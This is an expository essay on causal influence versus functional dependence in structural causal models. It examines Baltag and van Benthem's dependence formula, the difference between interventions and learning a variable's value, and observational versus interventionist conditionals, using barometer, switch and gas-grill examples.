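Both examples have two routes from cause to effect. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), a paper on explaining the answers to database queries, proves that its own notion of a functional cause is not transitive in general, but is transitive if the only connection runs through the intermediate variable. For total causation between variables, having a single route does not always guarantee transitivity. Let x be 0 or 1, let y := x + 1 with range {0, 1, 2}, and let z be 0 if y is 0 and 1 otherwise. Changing x from 0 to 1 changes y from 1 to 2, and setting y to 0 changes z from 1 to 0. But neither value of x makes y 0, so changing x never changes z. This cannot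 happen if all three variables have two values and no other inputs, because each equation must then either copy or flip its input.

### Influence without dependence

The dependence graphs so far have included relations that are not causal, but a dependence graph can also miss a causal relation. Let x and w be free binary variables, and let y := x AND w. Then x influences y, because changing x changes y when w is 1. But x alone does not determine y, since y can be 0 or 1 when x is 1. The only dependence left is the local one at x = 0, where y must be 0.

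In the staircase example, flipping switch x always changes the light y, whatever the position of the other switch, so x has about as much influence on y as possible. Yet the light may be on or off for either position of x, which makes y independent of x in Baltag and van Benthem's sense.

Dependence of y on x requires that all admissible assignments with the same x have the same y, whereas influence requires that different values of x give different values of y for some setting of the other inputs. Other causes of y can therefore remove its dependence on x without removing x's influence on it.

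A cause need not be sufficient for its effect, and it need not be necessary either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Billy and Suzy both have a grievance against a neighbor. Billy breaks the neighbor's window with a rock, and Suzy, who would have broken it if he hadn't, stays home. Almost everyone would say that Billy's grievance caused the damage, although the window would have broken without it. The encyclopedia calls this relation between particular events "causation" and uses "influence" for relations between variables. Billy's grievance also influences whether the window breaks, but this shows only if we vary Suzy's grievance too. When she has none, the window breaks if and only if Billy has one.

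### Choosing a strategy in a game

Baltag and van Benthem give an example in which a person's choice creates a dependence. The first player moves left or right (x), and the second player sees this move and then also moves left or right (y). At first, all four pairs of moves are possible, and x and y are independent. The second player then picks a strategy, which specifies a reply to each possible first move. This rules out two of the four pairs, so x now determines y.

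There are four strategies, and D_x y holds under all of them.

| Strategy | Remaining pairs | Does setting x change y? |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 00, 10 | No |
| Always right | 01, 11 | No |
| Copy | 00, 11 | Yes |
| Do the opposite | 01, 10 | Yes |

The new dependence is causal for two of the strategies. A player who copies follows the mechanism y := x, and would have moved differently if the first player had. Under the same strategy y also determines x, but this dependence runs opposite to the causal direction, since the first player has already moved. Under the other two strategies y is constant, so D_x y holds trivially.

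Baltag and van Benthem reject the common view that a player who commits to a strategy beforehand acts independently of the opponent. They think this view confuses deliberation before the game with play during it, when the player still responds to the opponent's moves. Their objection holds for strategies that copy or reverse the opponent's move, but not for "always left", which is the same whatever the opponent does. They also consider a version in which the second player can't see the first move. Game theory then allows only the strategies "always left" and "always right". The dependence D_x y still holds, even though the second player gets no information about x.

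The copying strategy leaves the pairs 00 and 11, the same pairs that remained for the two switches when the light was off. The dependence is causal in the game but not on the staircase. To see why, let s be 0 if the second player copies and 1 if the player does the opposite. Then y := x XOR s, which has the same form as the equation for the light. Choosing to copy fixes s, an *input* of the equation, and x still causes y. Keeping only the cases with the light off fixes the *output* of the light's equation, and neither switch affects the other. If someone flips one switch, the other stays where it is, the light comes on, and the case drops out of the sample.

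A rule that someone chooses to follow can also create causal and non-causal dependences together. *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an experimenter who observes the air pressure and freely sets a barometer's dial to match it. The pressure then influences the dial through the experimenter's rule, and the dial remains correlated with storms, which it does not cause. The entry uses this case against the theory of the philosophers Menzies and Price, which explains causation through correlations that persist when an agent freely brings about the supposed cause.

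### What the separate decision has to settle

Baltag and van Benthem write that singling out the causal relations takes "a separate decision", but they do not describe it. When they discuss databases, they also leave to an outside decision which regularities are essential and which are accidental. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) defends the view that causation is essentially a mathematical function from causes to effects. The paper adds that a functional dependency, as database theorists use the term, leaves out the function itself, so it uses a relation that includes the function.

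Specifying the function that relates two variables is not enough to determine whether the relation is causal. In the barometer model, S = P and S = B are both functions that give the right value in every solution. If we take only the functions in the structural equations, we get the causal ones, but only because whoever wrote the equations had already decided which relations were causal.

To decide which relations are causal, we must first identify which variables have a mechanism, and then choose each one's inputs from the sets of variables that determine it. In the barometer model, the candidates for S are {P}, {B} and {P, B}. Choosing the smallest set does not work, because {P} and {B} are equally small, and because the right answer might be {P, B}, as it would be if the equation were S := P AND B, which has the same solutions. Bonet proves that the smallest set of variables that screens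 a variable from the influence of all others is unique, but that result is about interventions, and a variable can have more than one smallest determining set.

Choosing the inputs also recovers arrows that single-variable dependences miss. On the staircase, neither switch alone determines the light, but the pair {x, w} does, and choosing that pair as the inputs gives an arrow from each switch to the light. The equation must then also specify the output for combinations of inputs that never occur. If assignments are missing, someone has to say whether a mechanism excludes them or they are absent only from the sample.

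The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two models that agree on every observation and differ only in which equation they use as the mechanism for one variable. With all coefficients set to 1, the first model has the equations Y := X + U and Z := X + Y + V, where U and V are unmeasured. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 2X + U + V. The second model keeps the equation for Y but uses this result as the mechanism for Z. An intervention that raises Y by 1 therefore raises Z by 1 in the first model but leaves Z unchanged in the second.

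## Can causal influence be defined by a formula about dependence?

Baltag and van Benthem propose a formula for causal influence that mentions only dependence. They express "x influences the endogenous variable y" as

D_{V−{y}} y and not D_{V−{y,x}} y

where V is the set of all variables. In words, all the other variables together determine y, and without x they do not.

The formula amounts to a search for a certain pair of assignments. The other variables determine y if no two admissible assignments differ in y alone. Without x they fail to determine y if two admissible assignments have different values of y but agree on everything else except perhaps x. Those two must also differ in x, since otherwise they would differ in y alone. So the formula holds from x to y if

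- no two admissible assignments differ only in y, and
- some two admissible assignments differ in x and y and in nothing else.

This is the global reading, which considers the whole set of assignments at once. Both conditions are necessary. If x and y are the results of two unrelated coin tosses, all four pairs of values are admissible. The pairs 00 and 11 differ in both variables, although neither toss affects the other. The formula correctly fails because 00 and 01 differ only in y.

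### The notion behind the formula

Baltag and van Benthem credit the notion to *Causality* (2009) by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is closely related to causal relevance, which Pearl and David Galles studied in "Axioms of Causal Relevance" (1997). Bonet explains causal relevance as whether changing X would alter Y while Z is held fixed. The philosophers Patrick Suppes and Wesley Salmon had tried to analyze this idea with probabilities, whereas Galles and Pearl used interventions on structural equations.

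*Agent Incentives* (2021), which applies causal models to the incentives of agents, restates their definition. X is causally irrelevant to Y given Z if changing X never changes Y while an intervention holds Z fixed. This must hold for all values of the exogenous variables, and also when the intervention fixes any further variables W. In the gas grill example, the gas level is relevant to whether the meat cooks, but irrelevant given the flame, because the gas cooks the meat only through the flame.

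The further variables W matter when influences cancel, as in Makhija's example with B := A and Y := A XOR B. A still counts as relevant to Y, because setting A changes Y when an intervention also holds B fixed.

Bonet proves that the causal graph has an arrow from one endogenous variable x to another, y, exactly when x is relevant to y given all the remaining endogenous variables. If x is relevant to y given a smaller set Z, then some directed path leads from x to y without passing through Z. But such a path can exist without relevance, as in the earlier chain with y := x + 1.

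*Thinking About Causation* (Barbero, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) defines direct causal influence from the equations, using the same test that Makhija uses for arrows. It also gives an equivalent definition using interventions, in which one sets all the other variables to some values and compares two settings of x.

The dependence formula has the same structure, but it holds the other variables fixed by comparing two admissible assignments that agree on them. It can therefore use only combinations of values that occur in an admissible assignment, while an intervention can hold variables at any combination.

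### One equation at a time

The formula works on the set of all assignments that satisfy y's equation, with every other variable free to take any value. If the equation is y := f(x, z), where z stands for the values of all the variables other than x and y, then no two assignments in the set differ only in y, because f returns one value for each input.

If the causal graph has an arrow from x to y, there are values x, x′ and z for which f(x, z) and f(x′, z) differ. Every variable except y is free, so both inputs occur in the set, and the two resulting assignments differ only in x and y. Conversely, if two assignments in the set differ only in x and y, their inputs to f differ only in x, and f returns different values for them. So the formula holds from x to y exactly when the graph has an arrow from x to y.

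For the storm's equation, S := P, this set is {000, 010, 101, 111}, in the order P, B, S. The assignments 000 and 101 differ only in P and S, so the formula holds from P to S. No two assignments differ only in B and S, so it does not hold from B to S. In 010 and 101, the barometer shows the wrong pressure. These two assignments violate B's equation, but without them the formula would not hold from P to S.

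This success depends on knowing that S is the variable with the equation. If two assignments differ in exactly P and S, they do so whichever variable we regard as the cause. Since no two assignments in the set differ only in P, the formula also holds from S to P. Baltag and van Benthem avoid this result by applying the formula only when y is endogenous, but a dependence model doesn't record which variables are endogenous.

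The same thing happens with every linear equation, such as y := x + w. Baltag and van Benthem mention the Steinitz exchange principle, which holds for linear dependence. It says that if a set Z together with x determines y, then either Z alone determines y, or Z together with y determines x. Let Z contain all variables except x and y, and suppose the formula holds from x to y. Then Z and x together determine y, but Z alone does not, so by the principle Z and y together determine x. Z alone doesn't determine x, because if it did, it would also determine y. So the formula also holds from y to x.

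In the example, the values of w and y determine the value of x, because x = y − w, but the mechanism runs only from x and w to y.

This reversal fails for some equations, such as y := x AND w. When w = 0, y is 0 whether x is 0 or 1. Two assignments therefore agree on w and y but differ in x, so the formula does not hold from y to x.

### At one assignment or in the whole model

Baltag and van Benthem read D_X y locally, so their formula as written is a claim about the current assignment. The table shows both readings for y := x AND w, where x and w are free.

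| x | w | y | Formula from x to y | Formula from w to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Global reading | | | Yes | Yes |

When w is 0, y is 0 whatever x is, so w alone determines y and the local formula fails from x to y. When w is 1, y equals x, and the local formula holds. For y's own equation with free inputs, the local formula holds exactly when some change in x would change y, given the actual values of the other variables. The global formula holds exactly when some change in x would change y for at least one combination of the other variables' values, which is what an arrow represents.

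A third option, requiring the local formula to hold at every assignment, is too strict for arrows. It would keep both arrows into y for y := x XOR w, where flipping one input always flips y, but remove both for y := x AND w.

The local reading is closer to what Halpern and Hitchcock call counterfactual dependence, which holds in a given situation if intervening on one variable can make a difference to another. They treat it as sufficient but not necessary for actual causation, the relation between particular events such as the dropping of a match and a fire. It isn't necessary because it can fail when there is more than one sufficient cause. Suppose lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. The local formula then doesn't hold from either the lightning or the match to the fire, although the global one holds from both.

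Nkoy (2022) argues in *Comparing Functional Dependences on Interventionist Counterfactual Causal Models* that a local logic is more fundamental and finer-grained than a global one for studying how dependence and causality interact. However, the global reading is the right one for recovering a causal graph.

### All equations at once

When applied to the solution set of a whole model, including the exogenous variables, the global formula never identifies a false cause of an endogenous variable. If the formula holds from x to an endogenous variable y, then two solutions differ only in x and y, and both satisfy y's equation. The equation gives different values for y in these solutions even though all its inputs other than x are the same, so changing x alone changes the result.

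In an acyclic model, however, the formula misses every influence between two endogenous variables. If x and y are both endogenous, the variables other than x and y include all the exogenous ones. Those determine the value of every endogenous variable, including y, so the formula is false of x and y even when x influences y.

The gas grill has six arrows, and the formula finds the four that start from exogenous variables:

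- With the igniter off, connecting the gas or turning the knob can change the gas level and nothing else.
- With gas flowing and no meat on the grill, pressing the igniter changes only the flame.
- With the flame burning, putting the meat on changes only whether it cooks.

But the formula misses the arrows from the gas level to the flame and from the flame to the cooking, which carry the effect of the knob to the meat.

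The formula can also miss the influence of an exogenous variable. The barometer model has only two solutions, 000 and 111, and they differ in all three variables. The formula requires two solutions that differ in only two variables, so it holds for no pair of variables and misses both P → B and P → S. In the case of P → B, P adds nothing once S is on the list, because S alone determines B.

If we drop the storm, S, and keep only P and B, the solutions are 00 and 11, and the formula holds from P to B. If we add S back, the formula no longer holds from P to B, although the storm plays no part in how the barometer works. For an exogenous x, the formula holds only if x can change y without changing any other variable on the list.

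This condition explains the results for three levels of pressure. With the insensitive barometer, whose solutions are 000, 101 and 211, going from normal to low pressure changes only the storm, and going from low to very low changes only the reading. The formula therefore finds both arrows. If the barometer reacts as soon as the pressure is low, the reading and the storm always change together, and the formula finds neither arrow. Of the 36 models with three pressure levels that use both arrows, the formula finds both in 24 and neither in 12.

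Cyclic models can behave differently, because their exogenous variables need not determine the other variables. If Ann and Bob each go to a party exactly when the other does, the solutions are 00 (neither goes) and 11 (both go). The formula holds in both directions, and each person's choice does influence the other's. The proof that the formula gives no false causes also covers this case, since it does not assume acyclicity.

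### Leaving variables out

That proof assumes that all inputs of y are on the list. In practice, some may be unknown or unmeasured, and the formula can then identify a variable as a cause of y when it isn't, or miss a real cause.

If we leave the pressure out of the barometer model, the possible pairs of values for B and S are 00 and 11. These pairs differ in both variables, so no two pairs differ only in S. The formula therefore holds from B to S, which would mean that the barometer influences the storm. It also holds from S to B. Both results are false, because the pressure changes between the two pairs and we can't hold it fixed once it is left out of the model.

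Leaving out an input can also hide a real influence. Let y := x XOR u, where x and u can each be 0 or 1 and u is unmeasured noise. With u included, the assignments 000 and 101 (in the order x, u, y) differ only in x and y, so the formula holds from x to y. Without u, all four pairs of values for x and y are possible, including 00 and 01, which differ only in y. The formula then fails because x alone doesn't determine y, even though changing x while u stays the same always flips y.

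If even one omitted disturbance can change y while every listed variable except y keeps its value, two admissible assignments differ only in y. The formula then fails for every candidate cause of y, including the real ones.

We could try to repair the formula by requiring less than full determination. Baltag and van Benthem define a conditional form of independence: y is independent of x given Z if, once we know Z, learning x rules out no further values of y. We could then say x influences y if y is not independent of x given all the remaining variables. When the other variables do determine y, this test agrees with the original formula.

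The weaker test helps in some noisy cases. If y := x AND u and u is left out, the possible pairs for x and y are 00, 10 and 11. The original formula fails globally because 10 and 11 differ only in y. But x = 0 rules out y = 1, so y is not independent of x, and the weaker test detects the influence. It still misses the influence if y := x XOR u, because neither value of x rules out any value of y. It also doesn't help when a common cause is missing, because the barometer's reading rules out values of the storm.

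### Inputs that never occur together

The formula works on a single structural equation because that equation also covers combinations of inputs that the model's other equations rule out. It fails on the whole model because the solution set contains only combinations that satisfy every equation.

Makhija's cancellation example shows how much this can remove. With A and B free, the assignments to (A, B, Y) that satisfy Y := A XOR B are 000, 011, 101 and 110. On this set the formula holds from A to Y and from B to Y, as it should. Adding the other equation, B := A, removes 011 and 101, where A and B differ. Y is 0 in both remaining assignments, so the formula no longer holds for either influence, although Y's equation has not changed.

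On the gas grill, 512 assignments satisfy the flame's equation, but only 32 satisfy all three equations. We can see that the gas level influences the flame by comparing two of the 512 assignments, both with the gas disconnected and the igniter on. The gas level and the flame are both 0 in one assignment and both 1 in the other, with all other variables the same. The second assignment is impossible on a working grill, since a disconnected grill has no gas, but the flame's equation specifies what would happen if gas were there anyway.

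No formula about dependence can define causal influence for all models. The barometer model and the chain P → B → S can have the same solution set. When they do, any such formula gives the same result for both, even though B influences S only in the chain.

To recover the whole causal graph with Baltag and van Benthem's formula, we therefore need a separate set of assignments for each endogenous variable. The barometer model needs two:

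| Equation | Assignments that satisfy it (P, B, S) | Influence found on the endogenous variable |
|---|---|---|
| B := P | 000, 001, 110, 111 | P on B |
| S := P | 000, 010, 101, 111 | P on S |
| Both | 000, 111 | None |

The solution set in the last row contains the assignments that the first two sets share. We can always get the solution set by intersecting the separate sets, but we can't recover the separate sets from it.

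Each separate set is an equation written out as a table, since it lists the value of its variable for every combination of values of the others. We must also know which variable each set belongs to. So the formula defines causal influence only after someone has supplied the structural causal model in another form.

We can produce these sets by intervening. For y, we would fix all the other variables at every possible combination of values and record y each time. Applying the dependence formula to the results is then equivalent to Barbero and colleagues' definition in terms of interventions.

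Their own example shows why observation may not be enough. A sprinkler works only if someone pushes a button and an electrical circuit is closed. Billie sees that nobody has pushed the button and that the sprinkler is off, but doesn't know whether the circuit is closed. Two assignments are compatible with what Billie sees, and the sprinkler is off in both, so nothing in this set counts as an influence on the sprinkler under the dependence formula. The button does count as an influence under the definition in terms of interventions, because pushing it when the circuit is closed would turn the sprinkler on.

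## Is setting a variable the same as learning its value?

Someone who reads 0 on the barometer, meaning normal pressure, can conclude that there is no storm, but someone who pushes the needle to 0 cannot, even though B has the same known value in both cases. Baltag and van Benthem still see updates that fix values as an "obvious counterpart" to interventions. Whether they are right depends on which variable we fix and what we want to know afterwards.

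### The two operations step by step

Learning starts from a set of admissible assignments, one of which is the actual state of the system. To model learning the value of X, Baltag and van Benthem keep the assignments that agree with the actual one on X and delete the others. In the barometer model, the admissible assignments, written in the order P, B, S, are 000 and 111. If the barometer reading is 0, learning it deletes 111 and leaves 000, so the observer also learns the pressure and the weather.

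To apply the intervention do(B=0), we replace the equation B := P with B := 0 and solve the equations again for each value of P. The solution is 000 for P = 0 and 101 for P = 1. The assignment 101, a storm with a normal reading, was not admissible before the intervention, because B always equaled P.

In *Counterfactuals and dependencies on causal teams*, Barbero and Yang (2020) describe the same calculation one assignment at a time. They keep the exogenous values, give the target its new value, then recompute the variables that depend on the target, causes before effects.

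| Before | After learning B = 0 | After do(B=0) |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 111 | Deleted | 101 |

Learning a variable's value never changes the actual state, and people can learn only true values. If the actual state is 111, nobody can learn that B is 0, but someone can set B to 0 by moving the needle, which changes the actual state to 101. The definition of an intervention also assumes that we can replace one equation without changing the others, which is doubtful for variables related by definition, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

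### When the two sets are equal

In the table, the assignment that remains after learning is also one of the two that remain after the intervention. In general, every assignment that remains after learning X = x also solves the model after do(X=x). Such an assignment satisfies all the original equations and gives X the value x. The intervention only replaces X's equation with X := x, so the assignment satisfies the new set of equations too.

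To see when the two sets are equal, take an acyclic model whose exogenous variables can have any combination of values. Suppose first that X is exogenous. X then has no equation to replace, so setting it to x only rules out its other values. The other exogenous variables still vary freely, and the equations don't change. The solutions are therefore the original ones with X = x, which are also the solutions that remain after learning that X = x.

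Now suppose X is endogenous. The altered model is still acyclic, so it has exactly one solution for every setting of the exogenous variables, including any setting that originally gave X a different value. Learning X = x removes the only original solution with such a setting, whereas the intervention keeps the setting and changes X. The two solution sets can therefore be equal only if X already had the value x in every solution, in which case neither operation changes the solution set.

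So the sets are equal if X is exogenous or constantly x, and otherwise the intervention leaves more assignments than learning does. Learning that the flame of the gas grill is at 3, its highest level, leaves two of the model's 32 solutions, because the gas must be connected, the knob fully turned and the igniter on, while the meat may be on or off the grill. Setting the flame to 3 by some other means, such as a blowtorch, leaves 32 assignments, because it is compatible with every setting of the gas, the knob, the igniter and the meat.

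Both assumptions matter for this result. Suppose two exogenous variables u and w always have the same value, so that only 00 and 11 are admissible. Learning that u = 0 leaves only 00, but setting u to 0 in each assignment gives 00 and 01, because the intervention breaks the link between u and w. The two sets therefore differ even though u is exogenous. In a cyclic model, the sets can be equal even for an endogenous variable that isn't constant. If Ann and Bob each go to the party exactly when the other does, learning that Ann goes and making her go both give the single assignment 11, in which both go.

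Setting a variable and learning its value can leave the same set of assignments but different causal models. Barbero and Sandu (2018) give an example in *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence*, with the equations Y := X and Z := X AND Y and all three variables at 0. Setting Y to 0 changes no values, but Y no longer depends on X, so setting X to 1 afterwards leaves Y and Z at 0. Learning that Y is 0 keeps the dependence, so setting X to 1 afterwards raises both Y and Z to 1.

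### What happens to the dependences

Learning can add dependences but never destroys one, because it only deletes assignments. Baltag and van Benthem's rule is that after we learn X, a set Y determines z at the actual assignment if and only if X and Y together determined z there before. For example, B determined S in the barometer model, so once we learn B, we need no further information to know S.

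That rule fails for interventions. After do(B=0), the admissible assignments are 000 and 101. B is constant while P and S still vary, so we need further information to know S, and the dependences D_B P and D_B S no longer hold.

Barbero and Yang show the same effect with an example that has four variables. U is exogenous, and the equations are

X := U

Y := X + 1

Z := 2Y + X + U

There are two assignments, one with U = 0 and one with U = 1. The table shows them before and after do(X=1).

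| | U | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| After do(X=1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| After do(X=1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Before the intervention, Y determines Z, because the two assignments have different values of Y. Afterwards, Y is 2 in both assignments but Z is 5 in one and 6 in the other, so Y no longer determines Z. Y influences Z, since it appears in Z's equation, but it determined Z only because the value of U, another input of Z, could be inferred from the value of Y. The intervention removed this connection between Y and U.

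After any intervention, a variable is still a function of all its inputs, because the intervention either leaves the variable's equation unchanged or makes the variable constant.

A dependence that isn't causal can also remain after some interventions. After do(B=0), the storm still determines the pressure, because the values of P and S have not changed. Breaking this dependence requires intervening on the storm. For example, do(S=1) leaves 001 and 111, where S is constant but P varies.

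Learning a variable's value can create dependences that setting it to that value doesn't. For example, if we learn that the staircase light y is off, the position of each of its two switches determines the position of the other. If we instead unscrew the bulb, which amounts to do(y=0), all four combinations of positions remain possible, and the position of one switch still gives no information about the other.

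### What happens to the graph

There are two common ways to describe an intervention. One replaces the target's equation with a constant, and the other, called graph surgery, deletes the arrows that enter the target. In a 2025 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, A. Zhang conjectured that these are equivalent. Makhija points out that they can't literally be the same operation, because one changes equations and the other changes a graph. Makhija's theorem instead compares the graphs that result:

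graph(equations after the intervention) = surgery(graph(equations), targets)

On the left, we first replace the equations of the targets and then draw an arrow wherever an equation still depends on a variable. On the right, we draw the graph of the original equations and then delete the arrows into the targets. Makhija proves that the two graphs are the same by checking the arrows into each variable. A target has a constant equation after the intervention, so it has no incoming arrows on the left, and we delete them on the right. Any other variable keeps its equation and therefore its incoming arrows. This argument also works for cyclic models, and Makhija has checked it by computer in the proof language Lean.

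In the barometer model, do(B=0) and do(B=1) both remove the arrow from P to B and leave the one from P to S. The resulting graph shows which variable someone has set, but not the value. The equations include the value, so their solutions differ: 000 and 101 after do(B=0), and 010 and 111 after do(B=1).

The theorem assumes that the graph shows only arrows that the equations use. Suppose the needle is stuck, so that B := 0, but someone has drawn the usual graph with an arrow from P to B. After do(S=1), surgery on this drawing leaves the arrow from P to B, while the graph of the new equations has no arrows. After do(B=1), the two graphs agree because surgery removes the unused arrow. Makhija proves that the two graphs agree for every intervention only if the original drawing had no unused arrows. The solutions are the same either way because they depend only on the equations.

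Another of Makhija's theorems is that an intervention in an acyclic model can change only its target and the variables reachable from it along the arrows. No path leads from B to S, so setting the needle cannot change the weather. Learning a variable's value can also give information about variables that are not reachable from it. A reading of the needle gives information about the pressure, which is upstream, and about the storm, which is on another branch.

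Makhija also proves that a series of interventions is equivalent to a single one that sets every target to the last value it received. Interventions on different variables can therefore come in any order, and repeating one changes nothing. If someone sets the needle to 1 and then to 0, the result is the same as setting it only to 0. No further intervention can restore the equation B := P, because each one only puts another constant in its place.

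Updates that delete assignments give the same result in any order, and a later one can't overwrite an earlier one. If the state of the system doesn't change, deleting the assignments with B = 0 and then those with B = 1 leaves none. Two contradictory observations therefore mean that one of them was wrong or that something changed in between. Two contradictory interventions just set the variable twice, and the second value replaces the first.

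### Two conditionals

The sentence "If the barometer reads 1, there is a storm" can be interpreted in two ways. Barbero and Sandu use a different conditional for each interpretation and evaluate both in a causal team, which is a set of assignments together with the structural equations that govern them.

- The observational conditional, written B=1 ⊃ S=1, says that S is 1 in all the assignments that remain after we delete those where B is not 1. Barbero and Sandu call it "selective implication".
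- The interventionist conditional, written B=1 □→ S=1, says that S is 1 in all the assignments that result from do(B=1).

In the barometer model, the observational conditional is true because only 111 remains after observing B=1. The interventionist conditional is false because do(B=1) leaves both 010 and 111. The opposite claim, B=1 □→ S=0, is also false. The team allows either pressure, and setting the needle doesn't determine which, so neither outcome is certain.

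We need only the assignments to evaluate the observational conditional. The interventionist conditional also requires the equations, or at least the parts that apply to the new combinations of values. Barbero and Sandu allow for teams in which the equations are only partly known. If neither an assignment nor an equation supplies a value, they put a symbol for the unknown result in the table.

Many questions need both conditionals. One example, which they take from Judea Pearl, asks how likely it is that a patient who received a treatment and died would have recovered without it. With X for treatment and Y for death, the statement whose probability we want is

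(X=1 AND Y=1) ⊃ (X=0 □→ Y=0)

We first select the patients who match the evidence and then change the treatment for those patients only. The order affects what we can learn. Suppose we read 1 on the barometer and then push the needle to 0. The reading leaves only 111, and the push turns it into 101, so we know there is a storm. If we push the needle to 0 first and then read it, we see the 0 we put there. Both 000 and 101 remain possible, so the reading tells us nothing about the weather.

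Barbero and Sandu prove with a numerical example that the order of the two conditionals matters. Let Y := X + Z, and let the possible values of (X, Z, Y) be (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3). If we set Z to 1 and then observe that Y is 3, only (2, 1, 3) remains. If we first observe that Y is 3, both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) remain. Setting Z to 1 then changes (1, 2, 3) to (1, 1, 2) and leaves (2, 1, 3) as it is, so Y may now be 2 even though we observed that it was 3.

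*Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams* (Barbero and Sandu, 2019) also derives a law about nested conditionals from the rule for successive interventions. "If B were set to 1, then if B were set to 0, there would be a storm" implies "if B were set to 0, there would be a storm", because setting B to 0 overwrites the earlier setting of 1.

### A noisy barometer

Real barometers are less reliable than the one in the example, and low pressure doesn't always bring a storm. Suppose that

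- the pressure is low (P = 1) with probability 0.5
- the reading B matches the pressure with probability 0.9
- a storm comes with probability 0.8 if the pressure is low and 0.1 if it is normal

Given the pressure, barometer errors are independent of storms. The table shows 1,000 days with exactly these proportions.

| Pressure P | Reading B | Days | Days with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 450 | 360 |
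| 1 | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 450 | 45 |

If we learn that B = 1, we keep only the first and third rows. They contain 500 days, 365 of them with a storm, so P(S=1 | B=1) = 365/500 = 0.73. We get the same number from the probabilities. After a low reading the pressure is low with probability 0.9, and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

To carry out do(B=1), we keep all 1,000 days and set the reading to 1 on each. This doesn't change the pressure or the weather, so there are still storms on 360 + 40 + 5 + 45 = 450 days. P(S=1 | do(B=1)) is therefore 0.45, the same as the probability of a storm when nobody touches or reads the barometer. Setting the needle to 0 also gives 0.45, but the probability of a storm on days when the barometer reads 0 by itself is 85/500 = 0.17.

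Setting the pressure is equivalent to learning its value, since the pressure is exogenous. The probability of a storm is 0.8 whether we learn that the pressure is low or make it low.

The calculation for do(B=1) relies on the causal graph as well as the table. The same frequencies would fit a chain from B to P to S, in which setting the needle to 1 would raise the probability of a storm to 0.73.

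Noise also makes learning and setting look the same if we consider only which assignments are possible. All eight combinations of P, B and S occur in the table, and learning B = 1 leaves the same four as do(B=1), though with different probabilities. The earlier result still holds because it applies to the full list of variables, which would include an exogenous variable for whether the barometer errs. On that list, learning B = 1 rules out low pressure with an erring barometer, while do(B=1) allows it.

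As in the table, Barbero and Sandu define the probability of a statement as the share of assignments that satisfy it, allowing several copies of the same assignment. The observational conditional then gives the usual conditional probability. They also note that in the standard notation P(y | do(x), u), u is always evidence from after the intervention, so the notation has no place for evidence from before. The order matters in the noisy model, where the probability of a storm is still 0.73 if we read 1 and then push the needle to 0, but is 0.45 if we push it to 0 and then read 1.

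### How far the "obvious counterpart" goes

Baltag and van Benthem's comparison works for exogenous variables that vary freely. Fixing the pressure by an update gives the same set of assignments and the same probabilities as fixing it by an intervention.

Learning the value of an endogenous variable can still give the right answer about the effects of setting it. Take the chain P → B → S with B := P and S := B, which would be correct if the barometer reading caused the storm. Learning B = 0 leaves only the assignment 000, while do(B=0) leaves 000 and 100. These results differ only in the pressure. S is 0 in every assignment, so either operation works for someone who cares only about the storm. In the barometer model, the results also differ in the storm, because the reading and the storm have a common cause. Barbero and Sandu point out that Pearl's rules for exchanging an observation and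 an intervention also depend on conditions about the graph, and that logic alone doesn't justify the exchange.

Where the sets differ, an update that fixes a value can't produce the result of the intervention, because the update only deletes assignments and the result contains new ones. Baltag and van Benthem mention that an update may also enlarge a model, at the risk of losing dependences. This would allow us to add 101 after deleting 111. But the set of assignments and the instruction "set B to 0" don't determine what to add. The barometer model and the chain both have the solutions {000, 111}, yet do(B=0) leads to 000 and 101 in the barometer model and to 000 and 100 in the chain.

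They also describe a more general framework called a "dependence universe", a family of dependence models with a relation specifying which models can change into which others. We could put {000, 111} and {000, 101} into one family and link them by the relation "someone sets B to 0". But we would have to supply this link ourselves, and it contains the causal information that the sets lack. Their definition also requires a change of model to preserve the current assignment. If the actual state is 111, the change isn't allowed, because 111 doesn't belong to {000, 101}.

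We can, however, turn an intervention into an update by adding a variable. Let H represent whether a person's hand leaves the needle alone, holds it at 0 or holds it at 1. In the new equation, B equals P if the hand leaves the needle alone, and otherwise equals the value at which the hand holds it. H is exogenous and varies freely, so learning its value is equivalent to setting it. The larger model has six solutions, one for each combination of P and H. Learning that the hand holds the needle at 0 leaves two solutions, in which the values of P, B and S are 000 and 101, the same as after do(B=0).

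If the model had such a variable for every possible intervention, we could reproduce all of them by updating on values. But this larger dependence model would already have to contain the outcome of each intervention, including the storm that comes while someone holds the needle at 0. To list these outcomes, we need either the structural equations or the results of actual experiments.

### When the model itself is uncertain

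So far only the state was uncertain, but a person may also be unsure which equations are right. Barbero and Yang represent this by a set of pairs, each consisting of an assignment and a system of equations that it satisfies. Someone who can't decide between the barometer model and the chain has four pairs, since each model allows 000 and 111. Reading the barometer rules out one pair from each model, so both models remain possible. An intervention changes each assignment according to the equations paired with it. After do(B=0), the barometer model allows 000 and 101, and the chain allows 000 and 100. If a storm then comes, only the barometer model remains possible.

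Halpern and colleagues add probabilities and choices to this picture. They define an observation as an intervention together with the values that someone then sees. A model that could not have produced these values is ruled out, and the person multiplies the weight of every other model by the probability with which it would have produced them:

new weight of M = old weight of M × P(values seen | M, intervention) / total

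The total is the sum of these products over all models, so that the new weights add up to 1.

Suppose we give the barometer model and the chain a weight of 0.5 each, and low pressure still occurs on half of all days. Without an intervention, both models predict 000 and 111 with probability 0.5 each, so observations never change the weights. If we instead hold the needle at 0, a storm has probability 0.5 in the barometer model and 0 in the chain, so a single storm rules out the chain. A day without a storm has probability 0.5 in the barometer model and 1 in the chain, which lowers the weight of the barometer model to 0.25/0.75, or one third. After ten such days in a row, its weight would be 1/1,025.

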